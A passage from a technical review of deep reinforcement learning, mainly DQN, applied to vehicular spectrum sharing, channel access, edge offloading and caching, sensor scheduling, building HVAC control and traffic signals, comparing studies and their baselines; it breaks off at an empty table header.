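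Ye and colleagues compared DQN with random sub-band selection and with a 2016 method that grouped links by position and load, gave each group some sub-bands and then improved the assignment by swapping. DQN achieved a higher total V2I rate and delivered a larger share of V2V messages on time. The researchers plotted these results as curves but did not state the rates or percentages.

Both baselines were weak. Any method should at least beat random choice. The grouping method maximises V2V signal quality and ignores the V2I links, and Ye and colleagues give this as the reason its V2I rate was barely better than random. DQN could also lower its transmit power, whereas the random method, as they describe it, chose only the sub-band. Some of DQN's advantage may therefore come from power control, which a simple rule could also provide.

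The most useful missing comparison is with *semi-persistent scheduling*, the method in the standards. *Sensing-Based Beamformed Resource Allocation in Standalone Millimeter-Wave Vehicular Networks* (2025) describes the 5G version. In Mode 1, a base station assigns the radio resources. In Mode 2, the cars choose for themselves, often by semi-persistent scheduling. A car listens to the reservations that others announce, rules out the times and frequencies they have taken, picks from the rest and keeps its choice for several consecutive messages. The older LTE standard has a similar mode. This method needs no training, so a learned policy has to deliver more messages on time to justify its training.

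### When every link learns at once

Each link treats the other links as part of its environment. While the others are also learning, that environment keeps changing, so researchers call it *non-stationary*. A toy example with two links, A and B, and two channels shows how this affects experience replay. Both links earn a reward of 1 if they choose different channels and 0 if they choose the same one, and each link tries to maximize only its next reward.

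Suppose B uses channel 1 nine times out of ten early in training, then switches to using channel 2 nine times out of ten. Suppose also that 80% of the transitions in A's memory date from before the switch, and that A tried both channels equally often in each period.

| A's choice | Average reward before the switch | Average reward now | Average over A's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
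| Channel 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |

A's training data still make channel 2 look better, although A now collides there nine times out of ten. A will rank the channels correctly only once more than half of its memory dates from after the switch. By then B may have reacted to the collisions and moved back. Even without a memory, two links that both switch channels after a collision will collide on channel 2, then on channel 1, and so on.

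Because Q-learning is off-policy, a vehicle can learn from transitions it stored under an older policy of its own, but this does not account for changes in other vehicles' policies. The reward vehicle A receives for choosing channel 1 depends on what vehicle B was doing at the time, and A's stored transition does not record B's policy.

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of stale replay data in the video game StarCraft. Each agent controlled one soldier in battles of three against three or five against five. Some earlier researchers had switched replay off to avoid stale data, but agents with ordinary replay did better than agents without it in every test, so stale data did less harm than having no replay. Without replay, the networks overfitted to the few situations that their current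 policy produced.

### Taking turns and sharing a network

Ye and colleagues had the links take turns, so that only one or a few changed their choice in each time slot. In the toy case, if both links are on channel 1 and only A may move, A switches to channel 2 and the collision ends. B can observe the result before its own turn.

Taking turns is slow. If one link moved in each millisecond, a full round of 300 links would take 300 milliseconds, three times the deadline, so a large network has to let several move at once. Taking turns can also keep links from reaching a better arrangement. Suppose that links A and B together earn 1 when A is on channel 1 and B is on channel 2, 2 when they swap, because the channels then suit them better, and 0 when they collide. From the first arrangement, they can reach the better one only by moving together or passing through a collision. In their review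 *Deep Learning based Wireless Resource Allocation with Application to Vehicular Networks*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2019), members of the same research group, concede that taking turns inevitably leads to suboptimal results for this kind of reason.

All the links in the 2018 design also used copies of one network. Sharing the weights pools experience from all the links, and a car that joins the road can start with a trained copy. But links that observe the same thing then pick the same sub-band. Their observations usually differ, though not always by enough to prevent this. In *Mode 0*, Jiang and Gu (2026) trained a single policy for five cars with MAPPO, and it failed to spread them over separate channels within the training time, while cars that each had their own policy learned to separate.

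### Correcting or labelling old experience

Foerster and colleagues tested two ways of keeping the replay memory useful while all the agents learn at once. The first is *importance sampling*, which gives each stored transition a weight:

weight = probability of the others' actions now / probability when the agent stored them

In the toy case, B used to choose channel 1 with probability 0.9 and now does so with probability 0.1. An old transition in which B was on channel 1 gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, while one in which B was on channel 2 gets a weight of 9. With these weights, the old data alone give channel 1 a value of 0.9 for A, which is now correct. However, the 10% of transitions in which B was on channel 2 carry 90% of the total weight, so the estimate can vary widely when there are few of them. Foerster and colleagues capped the weights at 2 to limit this variation. In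 the toy case, the cap would lower the estimate to 0.67, still well above the 0.33 for channel 2.

Their other method adds a *fingerprint* to every observation instead of changing the weights. The fingerprint consists of the number of the training round and the exploration rate ε in that round. The network can then learn, for example, that channel 2 was the better choice in round 500 and channel 1 in round 2,000. When the agent acts, it gives the network the current values. Two numbers are enough because the network only has to tell apart the policies that occurred during training, in the order they occurred.

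Fingerprints greatly improved the agents whose networks received information only about the current moment. Importance sampling helped these agents slightly, and combining the two methods added nothing. The gains were smaller for networks with an internal memory of the battle so far, and neither method helped these networks in the three-against-three battles. Networks with memory could often use their teammates' erratic movements to identify a stored battle as coming from early in training.

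In *Spectrum Sharing in Vehicular Networks Based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Ye and Li (2019) applied fingerprints to vehicle radio. Four V2V links shared the sub-bands of four V2I links, and all four V2V links could change their sub-band and power level every millisecond. A fourth power level, −100 dBm, in effect switched the transmitter off. With four sub-bands and four power levels, each link had 16 possible actions, and the four links together had 65,536 combinations. Each link had its own DQN with the same layer sizes as before, and all received the same reward, so none could gain at the others' expense.

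They also rewrote the V2V part of the reward. Each link contributes its data rate until its message is complete, and then a fixed bonus larger than any rate it could reach. They had tried a reward of 0 before delivery and 1 afterwards, which matches the real goal more closely, but learning stalled because early attempts rarely earned any reward, much as DQN had failed in Montezuma's Revenge. With the new reward, training took 3,000 episodes of 100 milliseconds each, or five minutes of simulated radio time.

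This study compared its results with more informative reference points than the earlier ones did. One was the V2I capacity with all V2V links silent. Another was an exhaustive search that had exact data for every channel and picked the combination with the highest total V2V rate at every step. It delivered all messages at every size tested. The learned policies, trained on 2,120-byte messages, delivered all messages of that size or smaller, nearly all up to 4,240 bytes, and at least 95% up to 5,300 bytes. V2I capacity stayed within 14% of the silent-V2V limit even at 6,360 bytes. In one episode, two links with poor channels took turns transmitting while a third waited until they had almost finished.

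The new method also beat the 2018 design and random choice at every message size. It differed from the 2018 design in several ways, including the reward, the separate networks and the simultaneous moves, so the comparison does not show how much the fingerprints contributed. Liang and colleagues wrote that the policies' robustness to larger messages "should be taken with a grain of salt". After training, the agent always enters the final round number and exploration rate as the fingerprint, so the fingerprint gives a car no information about other cars whose policies differ from those it trained with.

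### Training centrally, acting locally

The reward in these designs includes the data rates of all the links, so no single link can compute it. A central program collects the experience of every link, calculates the reward and trains the networks. Each car then receives a trained network and uses it to make decisions based on its own observations. Researchers call this *centralised training with decentralised execution*. It is easy to arrange in a simulator, which already has all the data.

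Local execution still requires some communication. In the 2018 design, neighbours tell each other which sub-bands they used. In the 2019 design, the base station measures how strongly each V2V transmitter's signal reaches it and broadcasts the results. Receivers also report channel measurements back to transmitters, and these reports are assumed to arrive without delay.

Some algorithms make more use of the central training stage. MAPPO uses it to train a shared value estimate, while *value decomposition* trains the agents' separate Q-values to combine into the value of the joint action. In the simplest form, the joint value is the sum of the separate Q-values. This makes training easier, but a sum cannot represent the toy case, because A's better channel depends entirely on which channel B uses.

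A group that included Liang and Ye later moved the decision back to the base station. Each V2V transmitter used a small network to compress its measurements, and a DQN at the base station chose the actions for all the links. The review by Liang and colleagues reports that, with 36 bits from each link per time step, this reached about 95% of the result of an exhaustive search. A DQN with one output for every joint action is practical only for small groups, because each additional link with 16 actions multiplies the number of outputs by 16.

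### Changing layouts

Much of the later research used only four V2V links and four V2I links, and many studies did not report traffic density. Wang and colleagues tested the main algorithms on harder versions of the same problem. They simulated a 2 km stretch of six-lane highway with 4, 8 or 16 links sharing four sub-bands, at densities of 35, 123 and 500 cars per kilometre. They trained each of eight algorithms five times on every task and scored performance on a scale where 0 matches random choice and 1 matches a strong search method with full information.

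The easiest task had four links in fixed positions and a single decision. All eight algorithms averaged between 0.98 and 1.00, so having the links learn at the same time did little harm by itself. Differences between the algorithms appeared when one policy had to work for thousands of arrangements of cars. In the table, independent DQN and independent PPO give each link its own learner, with no central value estimate.

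| Task | Independent DQN | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 links, a policy for each layout | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 links, one policy for many layouts | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 8 links, one policy for many layouts | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 16 links, one policy for many layouts | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Same, with local measurements only | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

With 16 links, DQN scored 0.35 both on nine layouts from its training set and on nine others, so its low score on new layouts was not due to memorising its training examples, a common cause of such scores. DQN agents that trained on a single layout each averaged 0.80 or more on the same layouts. A single set of DQN policies could not handle the variety of layouts, even among those it had trained on.

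DQN's score rose from 0.35 to 0.55 when each link received only its own measurements instead of all links' measurements. Replacing the other links' measurements with zeros, without changing the size of the network, had the same effect. These results support the early designs' restriction to local observations, although Ye and colleagues had chosen it mainly to save communication. Central value estimates raised scores by an average of 2.5 to 4 percentage points when agents received only local data, but gave no benefit when agents received all the data.

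Wang and colleagues suggest that outdated replay data and errors in DQN's targets explain part of the gap between DQN and PPO, but they did not test these causes separately. Two differences in training also complicate the comparison. On the tasks with many layouts, the PPO agents shared one network and pooled experience from all the links, while each DQN agent learned alone. PPO also trained on nearly seven times as many steps, though in similar computing time. None of the eight algorithms used fingerprints, so the benchmark does not show whether the 2019 method would have performed better with 16 links.

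All three densities in the benchmark were part of the training data, so it does not show how a policy performs at a density it was not trained on. The review by Liang and colleagues reports some encouraging evidence from a related problem, in which DQNs that set transmission power in an ordinary wireless network still performed decently when the number of links differed from training. However, those DQNs did not have to choose sub-bands, and the links were not between moving cars.

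### Against the standard method

Jiang and Gu compared learned policies with an idealised version of semi-persistent scheduling, the standard method. The early studies lacked this comparison, although Jiang and Gu trained their policies with MAPPO, not DQN. Their simulated highway had as many channels as cars sending safety messages, so every car could have its own channel if no two chose the same one. On the traffic used in training, the learned policies delivered 94.0% of safety messages to the nearest receiver, compared with 89.7% for semi-persistent scheduling. On 100 new traffic patterns with cars arriving at random, both methods delivered just under 89%.

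A third method, which used no learning, did better than both. A roadside computer tracked the cars' positions and reassigned every channel every 100 milliseconds. It delivered 99.3% on the training traffic and 98.6% on the new patterns, but in the worst 5% of intervals on the new patterns, delivery was 92.2% or lower, below the 95% target. Jiang and Gu propose this roadside system as a new standard and acknowledge that their simplifications favour it on balance. The system also needs roadside equipment, and if that fails, delivery drops to about the level of the standard method.

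The learned policies in the 2019 study could change channel every millisecond, and frequent changes can be a disadvantage in dense traffic. *5G NR-V2X Scheduling Approaches for CPM Variable Size Traffic* (2026) compared scheduling rules, none of them learned, for messages in which cars share what their sensors detect. Frequently choosing new resources brought moderate gains on quiet roads but became counterproductive as traffic grew denser, because every new choice is another chance for transmissions to collide. Cars that kept their reservations had more reliable links, even when they had to pad short messages to fill the reserved space.

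Learning may help more when messages come at irregular intervals, because fixed reservations handle them poorly. Jiang and Gu cite a method for such messages in which every car learns both a policy and a value estimate. Its developers reported that it outperformed both semi-persistent scheduling and the standard's alternative, in which cars choose radio resources again for each message.

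## Channel access, computing, sensing and cooling in connected devices

In vehicle radio networks, each link's agent has to learn while neighbouring agents are learning too. Many control problems in connected devices need only one agent, so they avoid this difficulty. Researchers have tried DQN and related methods on four such problems: channel access, computing, sensing and cooling.

| Task | Observation | Action | Reward | Time step | Tests |
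|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel access | Recent channel choices and outcomes | One of 16 channels | +1 for success, −1 for failure | One packet | Simulation, recorded data |
| Offloading and caching | Available base stations, servers and caches | Where to run a task, what to store | Usually minus delay or energy, or the share of requests served from storage | One request or time slot | Simulation |
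| Sensor scheduling | Time since each sensor's last successful message | Which 3 of 6 sensors transmit, and on which channels | Minus estimation error | One round of messages | Simulation |
| Building cooling | Temperatures, weather, time of day | Airflow, dampers, water temperature | Minus energy use, often with a discomfort penalty | 5 or 15 minutes in live tests | Simulation, real buildings |

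### Choosing a channel without seeing the others

Low-power wireless sensors share their frequencies with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and microwave ovens. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Multichannel Access in Wireless Networks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) modelled a sensor with 16 channels, each either good or bad in any time slot. The sensor picks one channel, sends a packet and finds out whether that channel was good. It gets no direct information about the other 15.

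The outcome on one channel can still be a clue to the rest, because one source of interference often disturbs several at once. An exact solution would track the probability of all 65,536 combinations of good and bad channels. The solver the researchers tried ran out of time with more than five channels.

The DQN receives the sensor's last 16 channel choices and their outcomes. Each time slot is encoded as 16 numbers, one per channel: 1 if the sensor tried the channel and it was good, −1 if the sensor tried it and it was bad, and 0 if the sensor didn't try it. The resulting 256 numbers give the network recent history, as the four stacked screens did in the Atari work. The network has two hidden layers of 200 units and one output per channel.

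In the simplest test, only one channel was good at a time, and in each slot the good channel moved to the next position with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.9, the best policy is to switch to the next channel after a success and stay after a failure. This earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per slot, whereas random choice earns −0.875. DQN matched the best policy at all five probabilities tested, without being given the probability or the order of the channels. It also clearly beat a heuristic based on the Whittle index, a score that ranks channels by their expected value. But that heuristic treats channels as independent, so it could not use the order in which the good channel moved.

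Wang, Liu and colleagues also recorded real interference. Two radios about 20 metres apart tried all 16 channels in rapid rotation for around 17 hours, on a floor with eight Wi-Fi access points. Eight channels were so much better than the rest that a sensor could have done well by staying on one of them. The researchers removed those eight to make the task harder.

On the remaining channels, DQN had a discounted reward of 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the heuristic and −2.17 for random choice. If these are long-run totals with the study's discount factor of 0.9, success in every slot would earn 10. DQN would then have succeeded in about 55% of slots, the heuristic in 54% and random choice in 39%, so DQN's lead over the heuristic would be only about one percentage point.

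Replaying a recording also avoids the practical problem of keeping the sender and receiver on the same channel. Wang, Liu and colleagues propose running identical neural networks at both ends with the same random seed, though a lost acknowledgement can still make the two diverge. The researchers also had the program retrain the network whenever its reward fell sharply. In a simulation where the number of good channels dropped from eight to one, the program took about 60 rounds of training to find the best policy again.

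Mobile operators face a related problem when they decide how fast to send flexible traffic, which is data that can wait. *Applications of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Communications and Networking* (2018), a survey, describes an agent that sets these rates at a base station. The agent observes the cell's load, number of connections and quality. Its reward increases with the flexible traffic delivered and decreases with the harm to other traffic. In simulations using network data from Melbourne, the agent delivered up to twice as much flexible traffic as a heuristic. The agent uses A3C, a policy-gradient method that also learns a value estimate, although the survey classes it as deep Q-learning.

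### Where to run a task and what to store

*Offloading* means sending a computing task to another machine, often a server beside the road or at a base station. It saves work on the device but uses its radio. In an example with invented numbers, a task has 8 megabits of input and needs a billion processor cycles. The device runs a billion cycles a second and uses 2 watts while computing, and its radio uses 0.5 watts. The server runs ten times as fast as the device. The example ignores the time and energy needed to return the result.

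| Choice | Transmission | Processing | Total time | Device energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run locally | 0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 2.0 J | 2.0 |
| Offload at 20 megabits a second | 0.4 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.2 J | 0.6 |
| Offload at 4 megabits a second | 2.0 s | 0.1 s | 2.1 s | 1.0 J | 2.6 |

The reward is minus the sum of the time in seconds and half the energy in joules. Offloading is better on the fast link and worse on the slow one. The weight the designer gives to energy can reverse this decision. If each joule counted as much as two seconds, offloading would be better even on the slow link, with a reward of −4.1 against −5.0 for running the task locally.

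A device that knows the link speed and the server's workload can make this choice with simple arithmetic. Learning could help when these are uncertain or when one decision affects later ones. If the server has 1.5 seconds of work waiting, the total for offloading on the fast link is 2.1, slightly more than for running the task locally. Each offloaded task also lengthens the queue for later tasks. A Q-value can include that added delay, which the arithmetic for a single task leaves out.

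*Caching* stores popular files close to the people likely to request them. He, Zhao and Yin (2018), in *Integrated Networking, Caching, and Computing for Connected Vehicles*, combined caching with decisions about radio connections and computing. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Internet of Things* (2019), the state in such a framework includes the available base stations and caches, and the objective combines the gains from all three services. The algorithm is a DQN with the Double DQN target and a dueling network. Ye, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning for Vehicular Networks*, call the framework's performance desirable but give no figure or baseline.

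*Mobility-Aware Cooperative Caching in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2022) also uses the dueling design, in a DQN that helps decide what roadside units store. The researchers chose this design because some actions have no relevant effect on the next state.

The number of possible actions is a problem for caching. A base station that stores 100 files and could swap any of them for any of 1,000 others has 100,000 possible swaps. One system described in *Applications of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Communications and Networking* avoids scoring every swap by using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to propose an action and another to estimate its Q-value. The agent observes how often users requested each file over short, medium and long periods, and its reward is the share of requests it can serve from the cache. In simulation, the system beat a rule that always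 discards the oldest file, which is a weak baseline because it ignores popularity.

Offloading often combines a yes-or-no choice with continuous settings such as transmission power. In *ICV Task Offloading and Resource Allocation Based on Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zou and colleagues use a separate algorithm for each, with the aim of minimising energy use. Double DQN decides whether a connected vehicle should offload a task, and DDPG sets the transmission power and the vehicle's share of the server. In their simulations, the combined method used less energy than the alternatives and learned more steadily.

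In *Caching-Assisted Collaborative Task Offloading for Vehicular Edge Computing*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use deep reinforcement learning to let vehicles cooperate when their tasks depend on the same service. They argue that earlier designs often overlooked such vehicles.

### Which sensors may transmit

Many industrial plants have more sensors than radio channels, so a scheduler has to decide which sensors transmit. The *age of information*, a common measure of how current the data are, is the time since the sensor took the newest measurement that has arrived. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Sensor Scheduling in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Leong, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar quantity called holding time, the number of steps since a sensor's last successful transmission.

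Two readings of the same age can differ greatly in usefulness. Without a new measurement, the receiver has to predict what the process is doing, and its expected squared error grows. For a process described by a single number, the growth in each step is

new error = a² × old error + w

where a is the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks in one step, and w is the random disturbance added in that step. Suppose two processes both start with an error of 0.5 and have w = 0.5. After three steps without an update, the error is 3.75 if a = 1.2 but only 0.66 if a = 0.5. A scheduler that looks only at age would treat the two sensors alike, although the one on the faster-growing process needs the channel much more.

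Leong and colleagues simulated six processes and three unreliable channels. At each step, a DQN at the central gateway assigns each channel to a different sensor, which gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 actions. Its inputs are the holding times, the expected errors if no new messages arrive, and whether each channel worked in the previous step. The reward is minus the sum of the errors. The gateway is given a model of the processes but not the reliability of the channels.

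In one simulated system, the average errors over 50,000 steps were:

| Schedule | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random | 62.7 |
| Fixed rotation | 42.7 |
| Longest holding time first | 31.3 |
| Largest error first | 22.4 |
| DQN | 17.8 |

DQN also had the lowest error in ten other systems, where it beat the largest-error rule by 6% to 63%. Part of this advantage may come from how it matches sensors to channels. The simple rules pick the three highest-priority sensors but assign them to channels at random, whereas DQN can give the highest-priority sensor the channel that seems most reliable. The study does not test a simple rule that matches sensors to channels this way, so it does not show how much of the gain requires learning.

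Replay and the target network helped here too. Without them, the average error was higher in all ten systems, by 2% to 35%, but still lower than with any of the simple rules.

No schedule can keep errors under control if channels fail for too long while a process drifts quickly. Leong and colleagues proved that a schedule with a limited average error exists if

ρ² × (1 − q) < 1

where ρ is the growth factor of the fastest-growing process and q is the chance that the best channel recovers in the step after a failure. With ρ = 1.3, the condition requires q to be above about 0.41. The proof concerns the best possible schedule and does not guarantee that DQN will find one that keeps errors bounded. The gateway in this study also only estimates what the processes are doing. A remote controller would act on the estimates and change the processes, which the simulations do not include.

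Larger plants would need a different design, because DQN has a separate output for every possible assignment of sensors to channels. With 20 sensors and five channels, it would have about 1.86 million outputs.

### Cooling buildings

Buildings warm and cool slowly, so a controller has minutes to make a decision, and energy use provides a natural reward at every step. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building HVAC Control*, Wei, Wang and Zhu (2017) trained an agent to set the flow of conditioned air into each part of a simulated building. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this work with the first use of DQN for a heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) system.

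*Deep Reinforcement Learning: Framework, Applications, and Embedded Implementations* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that controls the temperature in a building. The agent observes the time, indoor and outdoor temperatures, sunlight and a weather forecast. It chooses among several airflow levels for each zone, a part of the building with its own temperature control. The reward subtracts the zone's share of the energy cost and a penalty for temperatures outside the comfort range.

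With five zones and, say, five airflow levels in each, a single network would need 3,125 outputs. Wei and colleagues instead trained one network per zone, with an output for each airflow level, and each network observed the whole building. They also scaled down the rewards and limited the targets to between −1 and 0. Scaling preserves more of the difference between small and large penalties than the reward clipping DQN used on Atari.

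In simulations of buildings with one, four and five zones, DQN cut energy costs by 20% to 70% compared with a rule-based controller. Temperatures were outside the comfort range less than 1% of the time. The savings varied so widely that the result is hard to apply to any particular building.

Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, tested a DQN on real cooling equipment at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The test room had six cubicles, with heated mannequins standing in for workers. Every 15 minutes during the day, the agent chose between two positions for the outdoor air damper and two temperatures for the chilled water, which made four actions. Its reward was

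−(energy in kilowatt-hours) − 2.5 × (degrees outside the range from 21 to 22.5 °C)

The temperature penalty did not apply at night. The agent trained in a simulator calibrated with measurements from the room and then controlled the equipment for nine days. The baseline controller ran for 22 days.

On days with an average outdoor temperature below 24 °C, the DQN used an estimated 16.8% less energy than the baseline after adjustment for the weather. It did this by opening the damper to let in cool air and by using warmer chilled water. The baseline kept the damper only 20% open during the day and did not raise the water temperature setting, so a simple rule that opened the damper in cool weather might have achieved much of the saving.

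On hot days, the DQN had almost no advantage. On one such day, it failed to lower the water temperature when the room became too warm, and a separate safety program intervened after an hour. Guo and colleagues suggest that the agent had too little training on hot weather, but they also report that training was unstable even with four actions.

They then gave DQN 48 actions in simulation and compared it with DDPG, which could set the fan speed, damper and water temperature to any value within a range. DDPG found a good policy in fewer than 40 training episodes. DQN's results fluctuated for about 300 episodes, or roughly ten hours of computing, and its final policy was still worse.

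Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a different algorithm in larger live trials. Their system, BCOOLER, was tested at a university cooling plant and in a building with shops, restaurants, homes and a clinic. DeepMind and Google worked on the trials with Trane, which provides building management systems. Every five minutes, BCOOLER observed 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as target water temperatures. The reward was minus the plant's energy use.

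BCOOLER also estimates action values, but it is not a DQN. Its training targets are the plant's measured average power use over a fixed period after each action, whereas DQN's targets include an estimate of the next state's value. The agent samples 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, discards those likely to break operating limits and usually picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. It trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

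The developers had no accurate simulator, so BCOOLER had to learn from the plants themselves. Each day provided only about 300 examples, as many as the Atari agent collects in 20 seconds of play. Records from the existing controller were of limited use because that controller kept many settings constant. Networks trained on those records often ignored the settings when predicting energy use, although the agent had to predict the effects of changing them.

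For three months at each site, BCOOLER and the existing controller ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The existing controllers had been improved before the trials, which made the comparison stricter than one with a typical plant. However, the trials took place between the hot and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when temperatures and demand were high, so the savings over a whole year could be smaller.

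*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as two field experiments, not as a broad rollout. Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one that cools Google's data centres. However, the survey does not count the data centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, because its controller might have been predictive.

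### Memory, time and energy on small devices

A building's controller can run on a remote computer, but a wireless sensor may have only a small battery and a slow processor. The neural network for choosing among 16 channels has 94,400 weights, excluding the constant added at each unit. At four bytes each, they take up about 378 kilobytes. Reducing each weight to one byte would cut that to 94 kilobytes, still too much for a chip with, say, 10 kilobytes of working memory.

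Training requires more memory. The study's replay memory held a million transitions, which would take up a megabyte even if each choice and its outcome fit in one byte. A target network would require another copy of the weights.

Computing time can also be a problem. One evaluation of the channel network needs about 94,400 multiplications, which would take 94 milliseconds on a processor that does a million multiplications a second. That could be too slow for choosing a channel before every packet. Training on a batch of 32 transitions takes about as much computation as 130 evaluations, or about 12 seconds on the same processor. Leong and colleagues needed about 60 milliseconds for each step of training and simulation on a desktop processor, with a network of about 1.2 million weights.

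Special-purpose circuits can run small neural networks much faster. Li, Wei and colleagues designed one for a network with 26 inputs, 30 hidden units and one output. Their circuit uses *stochastic computing*, which represents a number by the share of ones in a stream of bits. With numbers in this form, a single logic gate can multiply two of them.

| Circuit | Time per evaluation | Power | Area |
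|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 8 bits | 7.6 nanoseconds | 63.3 milliwatts | 1.06 mm² |
| Stochastic, 256-bit streams | 261 nanoseconds | 7.7 milliwatts | 0.06 mm² |

The stochastic circuit is much smaller than the conventional one and needs about an eighth of the power. But it takes longer, so it uses more energy per evaluation, about 2.0 nanojoules compared with 0.5 (power multiplied by time). It therefore suits devices with little space or a low power limit, but would not necessarily extend battery life. The circuit only evaluates the network, while a separate processor chooses actions and handles training.

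Another option is to train on a larger computer and send only the finished weights to the device. The larger computer can also make the decisions, as the gateway does in sensor scheduling. Making decisions remotely is harder for channel access, because a sensor would need a working channel to request a channel assignment.

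## Traffic signal control

A signal controller sits in a roadside cabinet with mains power, so the memory and energy limits of small sensors matter little. It usually chooses among two to eight phases, which is few enough for DQN. It is harder to write a reward that matches what road users need and to find out whether a trained controller performs better than existing ones.

### Turning a junction into a DQN problem

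Genders and Razavi (2016), in *Using a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control*, trained one of the first deep Q-learning signal controllers. They used SUMO, a traffic simulator also used in most later work, to model a junction with four lanes on each of its four approaches. They divided the last 75 metres of every lane into 5-metre cells, each roughly the length of a car. Each cell has two numbers, one for whether it contains a car and one for the car's speed as a fraction of the limit. That makes 480 numbers, plus four that mark the current signal phase. The cells form a grid, so convolutional filters can process them much as they process an Atari screen. *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Urban Traffic Light Control* (2017) describes a 2016 design by van der Pol that also turned vehicle positions into a grid.

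The agent had four actions: green for north–south traffic, green for east–west traffic, and a separate left-turn phase for each direction. A chosen green lasted two seconds, after which the agent chose again. If it switched from north–south to east–west, the program first inserted five seconds of yellow and five seconds of red on all approaches. An agent that switched every time would show green for only two seconds in every twelve. A minimum green time prevents the most rapid switching, but the agent still has to learn that each change uses up time.

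Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, gave a DQN more realistic inputs. They modelled a junction in Greater Manchester and calibrated the model with three and a half months of data from roadside cameras. The agent observes which phase is active and which detector zones were occupied over the past 12 seconds, sampled every 0.6 seconds. Once the minimum green has passed, it decides every 0.6 seconds whether to hold the green or give it to the other road. Before the green returns to the main road, the controller has to run a short right-turn phase, so the agent must commit before it can observe the traffic that the main-road green will serve.

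Many American junctions have eight phases in two groups, called rings, and the controller shows one phase from each ring at a time. Only eight pairs of phases are compatible, and timing rules exclude some of these at any given moment. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) reproduce this arrangement and control it with a PPO agent rather than DQN. They point out that many learned controllers have used simpler arrangements.

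### From position grids to predicted routes

Genders and Razavi trained their agent on 1,600 episodes of 75 minutes, or about 83 days of traffic. It used experience replay but computed its targets without a separate target network. Cumulative delay averaged 719 seconds, compared with 4,085 for a second learned agent, and the average queue was 13 cars instead of 33. The second agent was a weak baseline because it had a single small hidden layer, observed only queue lengths and the signal phase, and learned without replay. The experiment did not compare either agent with an ordinary traffic signal.

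*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light Control in Vehicular Networks* (2018) added a target network, Double DQN, a dueling network and prioritised replay. Its agent adjusts how long each phase lasts in the next cycle, which keeps the order of phases predictable for drivers. In *Double deep network-based traffic signal optimization method* (2026), Dai and Li let a Double DQN choose both the order and the durations. In their simulations of one junction, queues and travel times were shorter than with fixed-time or actuated control, especially in medium and heavy traffic.

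Other researchers simplified the inputs. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) argues that complicated observations and rewards require more training data and make the result less certain. It proposes a simple design and proves that the design can match the best timings from classical traffic theory in steady traffic. Genders and Razavi later compared three kinds of observation and found little difference in performance, which weakens their original case for detailed grids.

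*Traffic Signal Control Using Lightweight Transformers* (2023) describes two standard DQN baselines for networks of junctions. Independent DQN trains a separate agent at each junction, using the negative of the waiting time as the reward. MPLight shares one neural network among all junctions and bases its reward on the pressure used in max-pressure control.

All these agents observe only present or recent traffic. *FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds information about cars that have yet to arrive. In the paper's example, two cars wait on the north–south road and one on the east–west road, so a controller that counts waiting cars gives north–south the green light. But if four more cars will reach the east–west road within 30 seconds, it will have five cars to the other road's two, and giving it the green light is the better choice. Navigation services already have the planned routes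 needed to predict these arrivals.

FutureLight turns the routes into a forecast for each lane. A simplified simulator keeps vehicles in order of their next arrival, and a trained model estimates how long each will take to cross its lane, given the lane's length and current traffic. The simulator then adds the wait at the signal. The forecast enters the DQN in three places: the observation, the reward and the training target. With k simulated rewards in place of the usual single observed one, the target has, in outline, the form

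r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × max Q(sₖ, b)

so less of it depends on the network's own estimates.

A red light delays every car behind it, so the simulator has to rerun its forecast whenever the agent considers a different phase. Xu and colleagues recalculate only the vehicles that the change affects and stop once the forecast covers the near future. On a New York network, this cut the time for repeated simulation from 48 minutes to 0.6. They also train the agent in the simplified simulator, which makes training more than 30 times as fast, and report consistent gains in traffic performance. However, the same model then produces both the training traffic and the forecasts, so the forecasts may match the traffic more closely than they would on a street where drivers change routes or do not share them.

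### Queues, delay, speed and pressure as rewards

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues varied only the Manchester agent's reward. They trained each version ten times, kept the best run and measured the average time that vehicles spent stopped. The table includes two controllers that do not learn.

| Reward or rule | 1,714 vehicles/hour | 2,117 vehicles/hour | 2,400 vehicles/hour |
|---|---|---|---|
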